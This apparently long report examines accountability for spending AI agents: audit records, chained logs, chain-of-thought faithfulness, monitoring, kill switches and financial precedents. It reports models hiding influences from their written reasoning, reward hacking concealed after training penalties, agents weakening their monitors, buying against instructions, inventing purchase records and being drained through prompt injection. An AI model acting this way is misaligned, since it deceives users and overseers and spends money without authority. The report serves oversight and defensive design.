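| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

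The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The harm is less clear than the influence, because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. People the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the rest to keep their book instead of taking $1. Slightly fewer wanted to keep it after learning about the sponsorship.

That result also weakens the argument from competition, which relies on dissatisfied customers leaving. Someone who paid $300 too much for a pleasant hotel may be satisfied and recommend the agent to friends. Disclosure might work better if software read it, since the agents in Allouah and colleagues' tests penalized products with a "Sponsored" label. But an "Overall Pick" badge helped products far more than the "Sponsored" label hurt them, so a platform that sold the badge could undo the benefit of disclosure.

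A rule about how providers earn money would be easier to enforce than one about their motives. If every merchant paid the same flat fee per order, the provider would have no financial reason to prefer one hotel to another, and an auditor could check the fees in its accounts. The provider would still earn more by encouraging purchases the family didn't need. A subscription would avoid both problems, but some people can't or won't pay for an agent, and a provider that doesn't charge them has to earn its money from someone else.

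## Recording what the agent did and why

A family that suspects its agent of choosing a hotel for the commission needs three separate records to investigate. An action record covers the pages the agent opened, the offers it received and the payments it made. An authority record covers who set the task, when, and within what limits. A reason record covers why the agent preferred one option to another.

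Companies can make records of what an agent did and was authorized to do very hard to dispute, because the hotel, the card network and the provider each observe part of the transaction and can sign a record of that part. But no outside party observes the model making its choice. The record of its reasons is usually text that the same model wrote, and a signature can prove that the model wrote the text but not that the text gives the real reasons.

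### A shirt the customer said not to buy

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a small dispute in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026). A customer asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the customer challenges the charge, three companies check their records.

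| Company | What its record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The order came through the customer's account | The instruction not to buy |
| Agent provider | The customer said not to buy | Proof that this charge came from that task |
| Payment service | The charge went through | What the customer had asked for |

All three records can be accurate and still not settle the dispute, because nothing connects the charge to the task. The customer might have ordered the shirt personally an hour later, or given the agent a second task. The retailer accepted the order because the customer had approved an access token weeks earlier that allowed checkout. The same gap between access and instructions let a travel agent book a flight after a parent had written "Don't book anything".

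Luitel compares this to his doctoral research, which followed organisations through years of data-breach records. When an organisation's identifier changed or failed to match, its history broke into several incomplete ones. He sets five conditions for keeping an agent's purchase in one piece:

1. The provider signs a record that ties together the customer's account, the particular agent at that time, and the task.
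2. The record contains limits for this task alone. For the shirt, the agent may search for 15 minutes, may not buy, and may not pass purchasing power to another agent.
3. Each request the agent sends carries a task reference, a random label that the retailer and the payment service also store.
4. Somebody checks the limits before each action. At checkout, the retailer reads the ban on buying and refuses the order, even though the access token would permit it.
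5. Every company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

The provider would also keep the customer's original words next to the limits it derived from them. By comparing the two, an investigator could tell whether the agent introduced a mistake that the customer then signed, such as the wrong weekend in the family's mandate.

The task reference provides the link but gives the agent no authority. Anybody could copy it into another request, so it counts only together with the signed record that contains the limits. Engineers already use similar labels to follow one operation through several computer systems. Even a random label can reveal a customer's movements if enough shops see it, so Luitel wants it to expire quickly and be visible only to the companies taking part in the task.

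The check before each action would have prevented the purchase as well as recorded the attempt. The customer would then get a receipt showing that the agent had tried to check out and that "the purchase was blocked because buying was not authorised". This check is also the hardest condition to put in place, because a retailer would have to install software whose only visible effect is to block orders, while retailers without it would keep those sales. The payment service may be a better place for the check, because a few card networks could cover many shops.

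Google's AP2 supplies some of this, including signed limits and signed receipts. Under AP2, a shop that asked for a mandate would have found none for the shirt. The headline on Fortune's reprint of Luitel's article, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), is therefore too harsh in calling the protocol "no help" when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. It is closer to the truth about refunds. AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss, and it doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone retrieves it later.

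Official standards are less developed for agents that act for shoppers than for those that work within firms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but the institute's initial work covers agents working inside an organisation and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, would require records of what agents do for users, but it doesn't expressly require evidence linking one company's records to another's.

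### How a log can reveal tampering

A digital signature on a log entry offers little protection against the company that owns the key, because the company can write a different entry, sign it, and delete the original.

Chaining makes this much harder. Each entry includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. If H is the function that computes the hash, then the hash of entry i is

hᵢ = H(entry i, hᵢ₋₁).

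Suppose the provider's log for the shirt has three entries. At 14:00 the customer approves a search but not a purchase, at 14:03 the agent opens the shop's site, and at 14:09 it places the order. After the complaint, someone at the provider changes the first entry to "purchase allowed". The first entry's hash then no longer matches the one stored in the second entry.

The provider could still recompute the second and third hashes to produce a false but consistent log. To make such a rewrite detectable, the provider has to give the latest hash to an outsider before any dispute begins. If the payment service stores h₃ with the charge at 14:09, the rewritten log will end in a different hash, revealing the change. With a common hash function, the payment service stores only 32 bytes and can't read the customer's instructions from them.

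This works for large logs too. A provider can combine the hashes of a million entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash is left for the outsider to store. Proving that one customer's entry is in the log then takes about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and doesn't reveal the other customers' entries.

A hash chain can't reveal changes that a company makes to its log before it sends the hash to someone outside. If the provider sends one hash a day, it has up to a day to rewrite entries. The chain also can't include an action that nobody logged, although the retailer's records may help, because an order with no matching entry at the provider is a warning sign. And if the provider's software records an approval that the customer never gave, the chain will preserve the false entry.

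The log should cover changes to the agent as well as its purchases. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) cites Two Sigma, an investment firm that settled charges from the US securities regulator for $90 million in January 2025. One of its researchers had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. Anyone reconstructing a bad trade needs to know which version of the model made it and who last changed its settings.

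Even an accurate and complete log of actions can fail to show whether the agent got the right result. Scott, in *Binance's Jeff Li*, describes an engineer who found that every step in an agent's log had succeeded, from planning to tool use, but the answer was wrong. A log of the family's holiday booking could similarly show a completed search, an available hotel and an accepted payment, even though the hotel was a 40-minute journey from the beach.

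### What Binance can't see

Sometimes the reasons are missing only because another company holds them. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers connect an AI agent of their choice to a separate sub-account, where it can trade but not withdraw funds. Jeff Li, the exchange's vice-president of product, said of these agents, "We really cannot see the reasoning of what the user's action is."

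The remark comes from an interview with the technology site TechCrunch, according to Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs*. Scott repeats it in a headline about trades that Binance's "agents make", which changes its meaning because the agents belong to the customers. tbreak explains that the reasoning happens in the customer's chosen AI app, outside the exchange's systems. Li was describing what his company can observe, so his remark is poor evidence that nobody could find out why an agent traded.

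A customer who lost money could save the conversation from the AI app and compare it with the exchange's list of trades. As in the shirt problem, each company holds half of the evidence, and a shared task reference would make the two records easier to match. Binance could also use the reference to request the agent's written reasoning for a suspicious trade, though it is harder to determine whether that text would contain the true reason.

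### Why written reasoning can mislead

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is an incomplete record of the decision. The model produces each word through calculations on long lists of numbers called activations, and only a small part of that work ends up in the text. Later calculations can draw on what the model has written, but they don't have to, and the model can leave out things that influenced it.

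A shopping agent could therefore favour a product for its position on the page but write that it chose the product for its value, giving the principal a sensible explanation that had little to do with the choice. In the mock shop described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to favour products in the middle of the top row.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports an experiment on this kind of omission. Researchers gave models test questions twice, once with a hint about the answer and once without. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do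 this almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned this in under 2% of cases. Sometimes they made up an argument for why the wrong answer was right.

These were exam questions, with no money involved, and both models are old. But a hint in a prompt is a lot like a sponsor's name in a provider's instructions, because either can influence the answer without the model mentioning it.

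### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

A developer who dislikes what a model writes may be tempted to train it to write something better. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not used for any released model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The system that applied the penalty could see the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

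Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

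In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning text, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the text caused the drop. But this was one small run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning.

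A firm should be careful about how it gets its payment agent to write tidy, compliant explanations. If the firm's provider trains the agent on whether auditors liked an explanation, the agent may learn to write what auditors like, even when it is inaccurate.

Leaving the reasoning out of the score may not be enough to keep it honest either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with openly available models, found that when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour, some models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. One plausible explanation is that their reasoning sounded honest before this training, and the penalty kept it that way even as the reward taught them to cheat.

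Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a more general argument from incentives. Suppose an agent in training gets 1 point for completing an order that breaks a rule, gets nothing if it obeys the rule and gives up, and loses 5 points if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, breaking the rule earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average. Training favours breaking the rule as long as the monitor catches less than 20% of violations. It also reinforces the reasoning that led to the violation, such as an argument that the rule was never meant for this case. So a model can learn to justify breaking a rule even if nobody grades its reasoning. Baum shows that training can have this effect under such incentives, but not how often it does.

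### How much a clean explanation is worth

A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence, mostly when it is incriminating. Andon Labs could identify some of the lies in its vending-machine tests because the models' reasoning showed that they had invented the figures. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that it helps further to ask the model follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind its replies.

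The difficulty is with explanations that look innocent. Let q be the share of purchases in which the agent took an improper shortcut, and s the share of those shortcuts that its reasoning leaves out. If honest purchases always come with innocent reasoning, the chance that a purchase with innocent reasoning still involved a shortcut is

q × s / (1 − q + q × s).

With q at 10%, the answer depends heavily on s:

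| Rate borrowed for s | s | Shortcuts among purchases with innocent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Google's run, at the start | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Google's run, at the end | 36.4% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unmentioned hints | 75% | 7.7% |

None of these rates comes from shopping, and the 10% is invented. Reading the reasoning cuts the risk from 10% to about 1% in the first row, which is well worth the effort, but it barely helps in the last row. The principal can't tell which row applies to their own agent, because silent shortcuts don't appear in the reasoning.

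The rate may also be getting worse. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Before Astra's release, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that it would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its thinking outside the usual written steps, where an auditor can't read it.

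### Reading the activations instead

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on the model's own account by examining its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One model writes a description of the activations from one point in the network, and a second model tries to rebuild those activations from the description alone. The researchers train both models together, so a description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse.

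For the family's hotel, such a tool might produce a phrase about the commission at the moment when the agent ranked its options, even if the agent's written reasoning mentioned only price and location. That would be a very good lead but not proof, because a close reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network examined. It recommends that auditors independently confirm any repeated theme before reporting it as a finding. It also warns against rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions, which could spoil this evidence as Google's penalty spoiled the written reasoning.

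Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans partly for these reasons. It used to aim for a complete account of how a network works, but now gives priority to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic already runs monitors on its products based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough yet to be the primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from full explanation a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

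Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial agents don't normally share. A family that suspects its provider of favouring certain hotels would have to ask that same provider to run the test. Unless an outside auditor gets access, the family has to rely on evidence it can collect from the agent's behaviour.

### Explanations or outcomes

The case for checking outcomes is that anyone can verify whether most purchases were right. If the family asked for size 42 and received size 40, the agent made a mistake, however well it explains its choice. Comparing the mandate with the receipt takes seconds, works with any model, and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. This seems clearly sufficient for purchases like nappies and trainers.

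An outcome is a less useful guide when it could have several causes. If the agent chose the distant hotel because it misread a map, the family can add a limit on walking distance, but if the provider had told it to favour hotels that pay commission, they should probably change providers. Some results also take years to become clear, and even then an investment's gain or loss may not show whether it was a reasonable bet.

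Firms that manage other people's money have an extra reason to keep these records, because professional standards require them to have a reasonable basis for an investment. CFA Institute argues that this duty still applies when software initiates the trade. Instead of explaining the trade as a human manager would, the firm has to explain why it designed the system as it did, including the limits it chose and the situations in which a person must step in.

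This demand is easier to meet because people wrote the limits and can give their reasons in documents that somebody approved at the time. It also draws attention to patterns that no single explanation would reveal. In one of CFA Institute's examples, a portfolio slowly becomes too concentrated although every trade stays within its limits. The agent could give a true and sensible reason for each trade, and the portfolio would still be too concentrated. The article suggests that investment committees look instead at how often the system operates close to its limits and how often people override it.

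The weakness of this approach is that a good design document may not tell a customer why their own order went wrong. Often the best available answer comes from applying the earlier test for commission bias to the disputed decision. If the provider has saved the request, the pages the agent read, its background instructions and the model version, an auditor can rerun the choice with one thing changed. Suppose the agent picks the distant hotel in 80 of 100 repeats, but in only 45 of 100 after the auditor removes the sentence about commissions. That is strong evidence that the sentence influences the choice, even if the agent gave a different reason. It doesn't prove that the commission determined the original booking, because the agent sometimes picked that hotel without the sentence. The auditor also can't run the test once the provider retires the model or deletes the inputs.

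### What it costs to keep the evidence

A receipt and a signed mandate take up almost no space. At 5 kilobytes per order, the records of a household's 40 monthly orders come to 200 kilobytes. If the agent also reads 2,000 web pages a month and the provider saves 100 kilobytes of each, that adds 200 megabytes, a thousand times as much. This is still cheap for one household, but a provider with a million households would have to store another 200 terabytes every month, so it may want to keep the full pages only for expensive or disputed purchases and store hashes of the rest.

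Reading all these records takes more effort than storing them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning, plans and tool use are long, arrive quickly, and are spread across components that can change or disappear. Simple questions, such as why the agent changed its plan, can become impossible to answer in practice. An investigator with a specific complaint and a task reference has a much better chance of finding an answer than a supervisor who tries to read everything.

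Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping every word. An order for gluten-free bread reveals a little about a household, but the agent's reasoning might include a child's diagnosis taken from a school email. Employees have a similar worry about agents at work. Town, a company that builds a shared knowledge base for firms, forbids employers to read workers' conversations with their agents and deletes session data after 15 days, according to Scott. This policy protects workers, but by the time someone notices a strange charge on a monthly statement, the explanation may already have been deleted.

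Different retention periods would ease the conflict. The provider could keep mandates and receipts for as long as a dispute is possible, and delete the reasoning sooner unless the customer files a complaint. If the chained log contains only a hash of each piece of reasoning, with random data added as in AP2, the provider can delete the text without breaking the chain. Until then, anyone entitled to see the text can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the original.

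Making reasoning readable can also reduce performance. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with reasoning that is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needs more computing in total. This is wasteful for a nappy order, because nobody will read the explanation. A firm about to send $50,000 to a new vendor might gladly pay for the extra computing, provided the firm also checks the account number.

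## Monitoring, stopping and reversing payments

A firm that checks every account number may still take an hour to notice that its agent is paying the same small bill repeatedly. Good records help explain the mistake but don't stop it. While an agent is running, somebody has to notice unusual spending, cancel the agent's credentials, halt any payments that haven't gone through and recover as much of the money already paid as possible.

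Suppose a fault makes a household's agent send $200 a minute in $20 payments. The loss depends almost entirely on what stops the payments.

| What stops the agent | Time | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| A parent notices, then needs ten minutes to find out how to cancel the card | 40 minutes | $8,000 |
| A parent notices and cancels the card at once | 30 minutes | $6,000 |
| A cap of $500 a day | 2½ minutes | $500 |
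| A limit of five orders a day | 30 seconds | $100 |

The limit on the number of orders would rarely inconvenience this household. The household places 40 orders a month, or about 1.3 a day. If the orders came at random, it would place six or more on about one day in 400, so the limit would block a legitimate order roughly once a year. Real orders cluster before birthdays and holidays, so this would happen somewhat more often.

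A daily cap also needs an alarm, because the cap resets each day. An agent with a $500 cap can reach it on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, spending $1,500 by Monday without exceeding its limit. After a burst of spending like this, the wallet should stay blocked until a person has reviewed it.

### Knight Capital

Stock traders have long used software that spends money faster than people can follow. One of the best-documented failures happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

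Knight's software split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders, which it sent to the exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, was still on the servers although Knight no longer used it. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code in place |
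| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs the new code on seven of eight servers, and nobody checks the work |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts repeating child orders without a limit |
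| About 45 minutes later | Knight stops sending the orders |

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Emails that could have warned Knight arrived up to an hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alarms, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop an order. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that blocked trades. Knight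 built up positions of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, which at an even pace would pass $2 million in under a second.

While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and kept trading while its technicians looked for the cause.

### What the market access rule requires

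Knight broke a rule that was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
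- reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- reject orders that fail a legal requirement, or that involve securities the customer may not trade
- keep everyone except approved people and accounts off the trading system
- send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them. It must also review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify compliance. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure, but because of a drafting error it certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

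Knight had checks earlier in the chain but nothing adequate at the last step, where a simple comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost.

### How far the comparison goes

The rule's main ideas apply well to spending agents. A limit has to block payments that exceed it, because an alert on a screen helps only if someone is watching and can act within seconds. The check should happen at the last point before the money leaves, and whoever runs it should be independent of the agent. A duplicate check would also catch the agent in the $20 example if its payments were all to the same shop for the same item.

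The comparison is weaker on errors of judgement. Knight's system had a record of how many shares each customer had ordered, so it could have compared that number with the shares it traded, but a numerical check like this wouldn't catch an agent booking a hotel too far from the beach. Knight's faulty server also made the same error every time and didn't try to get around refusals, whereas the Qwen agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial switched to invoices when email providers blocked it.

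Stock trading also passes through a limited number of regulated brokers, but a household's agent might use two cards, a bank login and a store credit balance, and no single company sees them all. Knight could sell its unwanted shares on the market, while a family can't resell a nonrefundable ticket.

An AI agent that trades shares through a US broker is already subject to the broker's controls under the rule. But the financial limits in those controls mainly contain the broker's exposure. An agent could lose all of a customer's $10,000 on bad but fully paid-for trades without reaching those limits, so the customer still needs their own limit.

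### Noticing a problem

An agent's own account of its spending is an unreliable way to detect problems. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports, citing internal company posts, that Muse gave users made-up information about purchases. Alerts should therefore come from the bank, card issuer or wallet, where the actual charge is visible.

Many errors don't look unusual to a bank. In November 2026 the investor Matt Smith posted his conversation with an agent that had added four cartons of 18 eggs to his grocery order. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why* that the agent first suggested it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list, though the list didn't include eggs, and then conceded that it had added them for no reason. A bank would see only a slightly large grocery bill, so catching the error requires comparing the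 basket with the list before checkout.

An agent can also spend money through a route that nobody is monitoring. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian report, retells the case of a shopper who wanted an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paid with the refund and skipped the usual confirmation. If the shop was still holding that refund, a limit on her bank card wouldn't have applied.

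Slow losses are even harder to detect. In 2025, Anthropic's office shop sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and each sale looked normal. A fault like this shows up only in totals, so every week or so a principal should compare money spent with goods received, even if no alarm has gone off.

Banks aren't well placed to monitor agents for their customers. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that major US banks have found outside agents working in customers' accounts, usually with login details the customers had supplied, and that many of the banks can't tell whether the customer directed a particular action. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking such agents, although it told Mills that it had seen no "rogue" ones on its platforms. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. This lets an agent look at the account but not pay from it, which removes most of the benefit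 of a spending agent. However, a separate monitoring program could use read-only access to watch the account without being able to lose any money.

### Stopping the agent

Closing the app on a phone may do nothing to a cloud-based agent such as one of OpenAI's Dots. Even shutting down the agent leaves behind the payments it has scheduled and the permissions it has granted. A sensible order for an emergency is:

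1. Block new payments at the wallet or card issuer, which works whatever the agent does next.
2. Withdraw its access tokens, signing keys and blockchain allowances at each service that accepts them.
3. Cancel scheduled payments, and orders that merchants haven't yet shipped.
4. Shut down the agent and any other agents it has hired.
5. Save the records, then ask for refunds or open disputes.

Finding the cause comes later, as Knight's attempted repair shows.

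Step 2 is slow when the agent has used many services, and some of them may not check for withdrawn tokens. The block in step 1 makes up for this only if all the agent's money passes through one wallet. A parent who has given the agent three cards and a bank login has four places to call, which is a strong practical reason to give it fewer.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage, such as leaving a family with flights but no hotel, or a firm with a half-finished trade that is losing value. The stop should therefore block new commitments but still allow cancellations, refunds and, for a trading account, sales that reduce the firm's holdings. A person should make those decisions, since the agent has just malfunctioned.

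In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. Whatever the reason, an agent must not be able to disable the controls that stop its payments. It shouldn't hold a password that lets it raise its own spending cap, silence an alert or reactivate its card. It is also better if spending permission expires every few minutes unless the monitor renews it, because an agent that disables the monitor then loses its ability to pay. But an ordinary fault in the monitor would also stop legitimate payments, which might be acceptable for groceries but less so for a bill due that day.

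A firm can measure how well these controls work by planting a harmless test payment and timing its staff's response. If staff take 12 minutes after the first alert to stop all payments, and the agent can spend $200 a minute, the firm should expect to lose $2,400 after the alert. Some banks are doing a version of this exercise. Mills reports that they plan for the "day after" a serious incident, so that they can quickly secure customers' accounts or restore access.

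### Which payments can be reversed

The payment method determines how much a late discovery costs.

| Method | Before the payment is complete | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The merchant can cancel the charge before collecting the money | The merchant can refund it, or the cardholder can dispute it through the issuing bank |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The sender's bank can often cancel a transfer it hasn't yet sent | The bank can try to recall it. For US batch payments, the sender has five banking days to reverse certain errors, such as duplicates |
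| Instant bank payment | It takes seconds, so there is rarely time | The payment is normally final, and the bank can only ask for the money back |
| Blockchain transfer | There is little or no time before the network confirms it | The recipient has to agree to send it back |

A card dispute still needs grounds, and those in Wagman's holiday example were weak. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for agents' purchases murky. Even an ordinary bank transfer can be impossible to reverse if the recipient has already emptied the account.

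These differences affect the size of the cap, as they did the budget set after testing. The cap can be higher for card purchases of returnable goods than for instant and blockchain payments, where the principal should expect to recover almost nothing. They should estimate recovery cautiously, because they are likely to recover a smaller share when there are many unwanted purchases. Returning 25 parcels, for example, is much more work than returning one.

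Cards are the best default for shopping at unfamiliar stores. Ordinary bank transfers suit a firm's regular suppliers, who would probably return a duplicate payment because they want to keep the customer. An agent should make instant payments only to payees the principal has already saved. Blockchain transfers make sense for payments so small that nobody would pursue a refund, and the wallet should never hold much.

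A principal can also make a fast payment reversible by delaying it. If a firm's wallet holds every payment to a new payee for 24 hours, staff have a day to cancel it. However, the delay leads to late deliveries and missed discounts.

### Two losses on a blockchain

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away about $450,000 in cryptocurrency by mistake. Its creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes the incident in the blog post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and permission to do as it liked. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who begged online.

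Then the agent's session crashed because one of its tool names was longer than 200 characters. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It resumed the habit but didn't learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth of tokens, checked the balance afterwards, mistook the whole 52 million for its purchase and sent everything. Pash suspected an attack at first but found none.

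The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000, but the recipient reportedly sold them for only about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings*. Few buyers wanted that many at once. The publicity also earned the agent so much in trading fees that its wallet soon held more than $300,000, but other principals should not count on recovering a loss this way.

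A cap on the market value of everything leaving the wallet would have blocked the transfer. Even a generous cap would have been enough, because the transfer was about 1,500 times the intended amount. A cap on purchases alone would have failed, since the purchase was only $300 and the damage came from the gift. The $50,000 Pash put in the wallet didn't limit the loss either, because other people could add funds. Another precaution, given the crash, would be to block spending after any restart until ordinary software has compared the wallet's balance with its transaction history.

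The other loss occurred in May 2026, when an attacker used prompt injection to make Grok, the AI model on X, and a trading bot called Bankrbot transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that a developer at Bankr, the service behind the bot, later said 80% of the funds had been returned. CryptoSlate observes that this depended on people coordinating after the transfer rather than on limits set beforehand. That is a good recovery for a payment no bank could reverse, but it required a recipient willing to return the money.

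### When many agents react at once

All the controls so far protect one principal from one agent. They do much less when many agents make the same move together.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have an agent managing $10 million of deposits at the same bank, and a false rumour spreads about that bank. Each agent has a 1% chance of believing the rumour and withdrawing the money. If the agents decide independently, about ten of them withdraw a total of $100 million, and almost never do more than 25 withdraw. If they all run on the same model and react identically, there is a 99% chance that none of them withdraws and a 1% chance that they all do, taking $10 billion out of the bank. The average withdrawal is $100 million in both cases. A firm that tested its own agent would measure the same 1% error rate in either case, so it couldn't tell which case it was in.

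Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, compares this with the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day, a quarter of the bank's deposits, and had arranged to withdraw roughly $100 billion more the next morning. Those customers had to read messages and press buttons, whereas agents could do the same within seconds. Better Markets also cites a UK survey in which the three largest suppliers of AI models supplied over 40% of the models that financial firms used.

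Even simple programs can herd. In *Intelligent financial system*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) note that early rule-based trading programs were linked to cascades of selling in the 1987 stock market crash, and they expect AI assistants and automated advisers to make decisions more alike.

Financial authorities treat this risk as growing and not yet well measured. In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks from AI to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In April the Bank told Parliament in a letter that it was simulating herding that could amplify a selloff, and denied that it was waiting to see what happened (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). By November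 the committee was warning that autonomous systems could worsen volatility and shortages of ready cash if many agents responded to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

*Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks that cross borders, has asked financial firms to build safeguards. The board's chair wrote in August that firms should prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through shared technology, but his main worry was cyberattacks, as *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) makes clear. Better Markets complains that the US banking agencies' April guidance on managing model risk left out agents.

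One reason to doubt the worst case is that two firms using the same model still give it different instructions, limits and data. Another is that withdrawing early is sensible if the bad news about a bank is true. Better Markets also argues that existing safeguards operate at human speed. This is only partly true of stock exchanges, where computers halt trading automatically and only the pause lasts minutes. The argument is stronger for bank deposits, which have no similar automatic pause.

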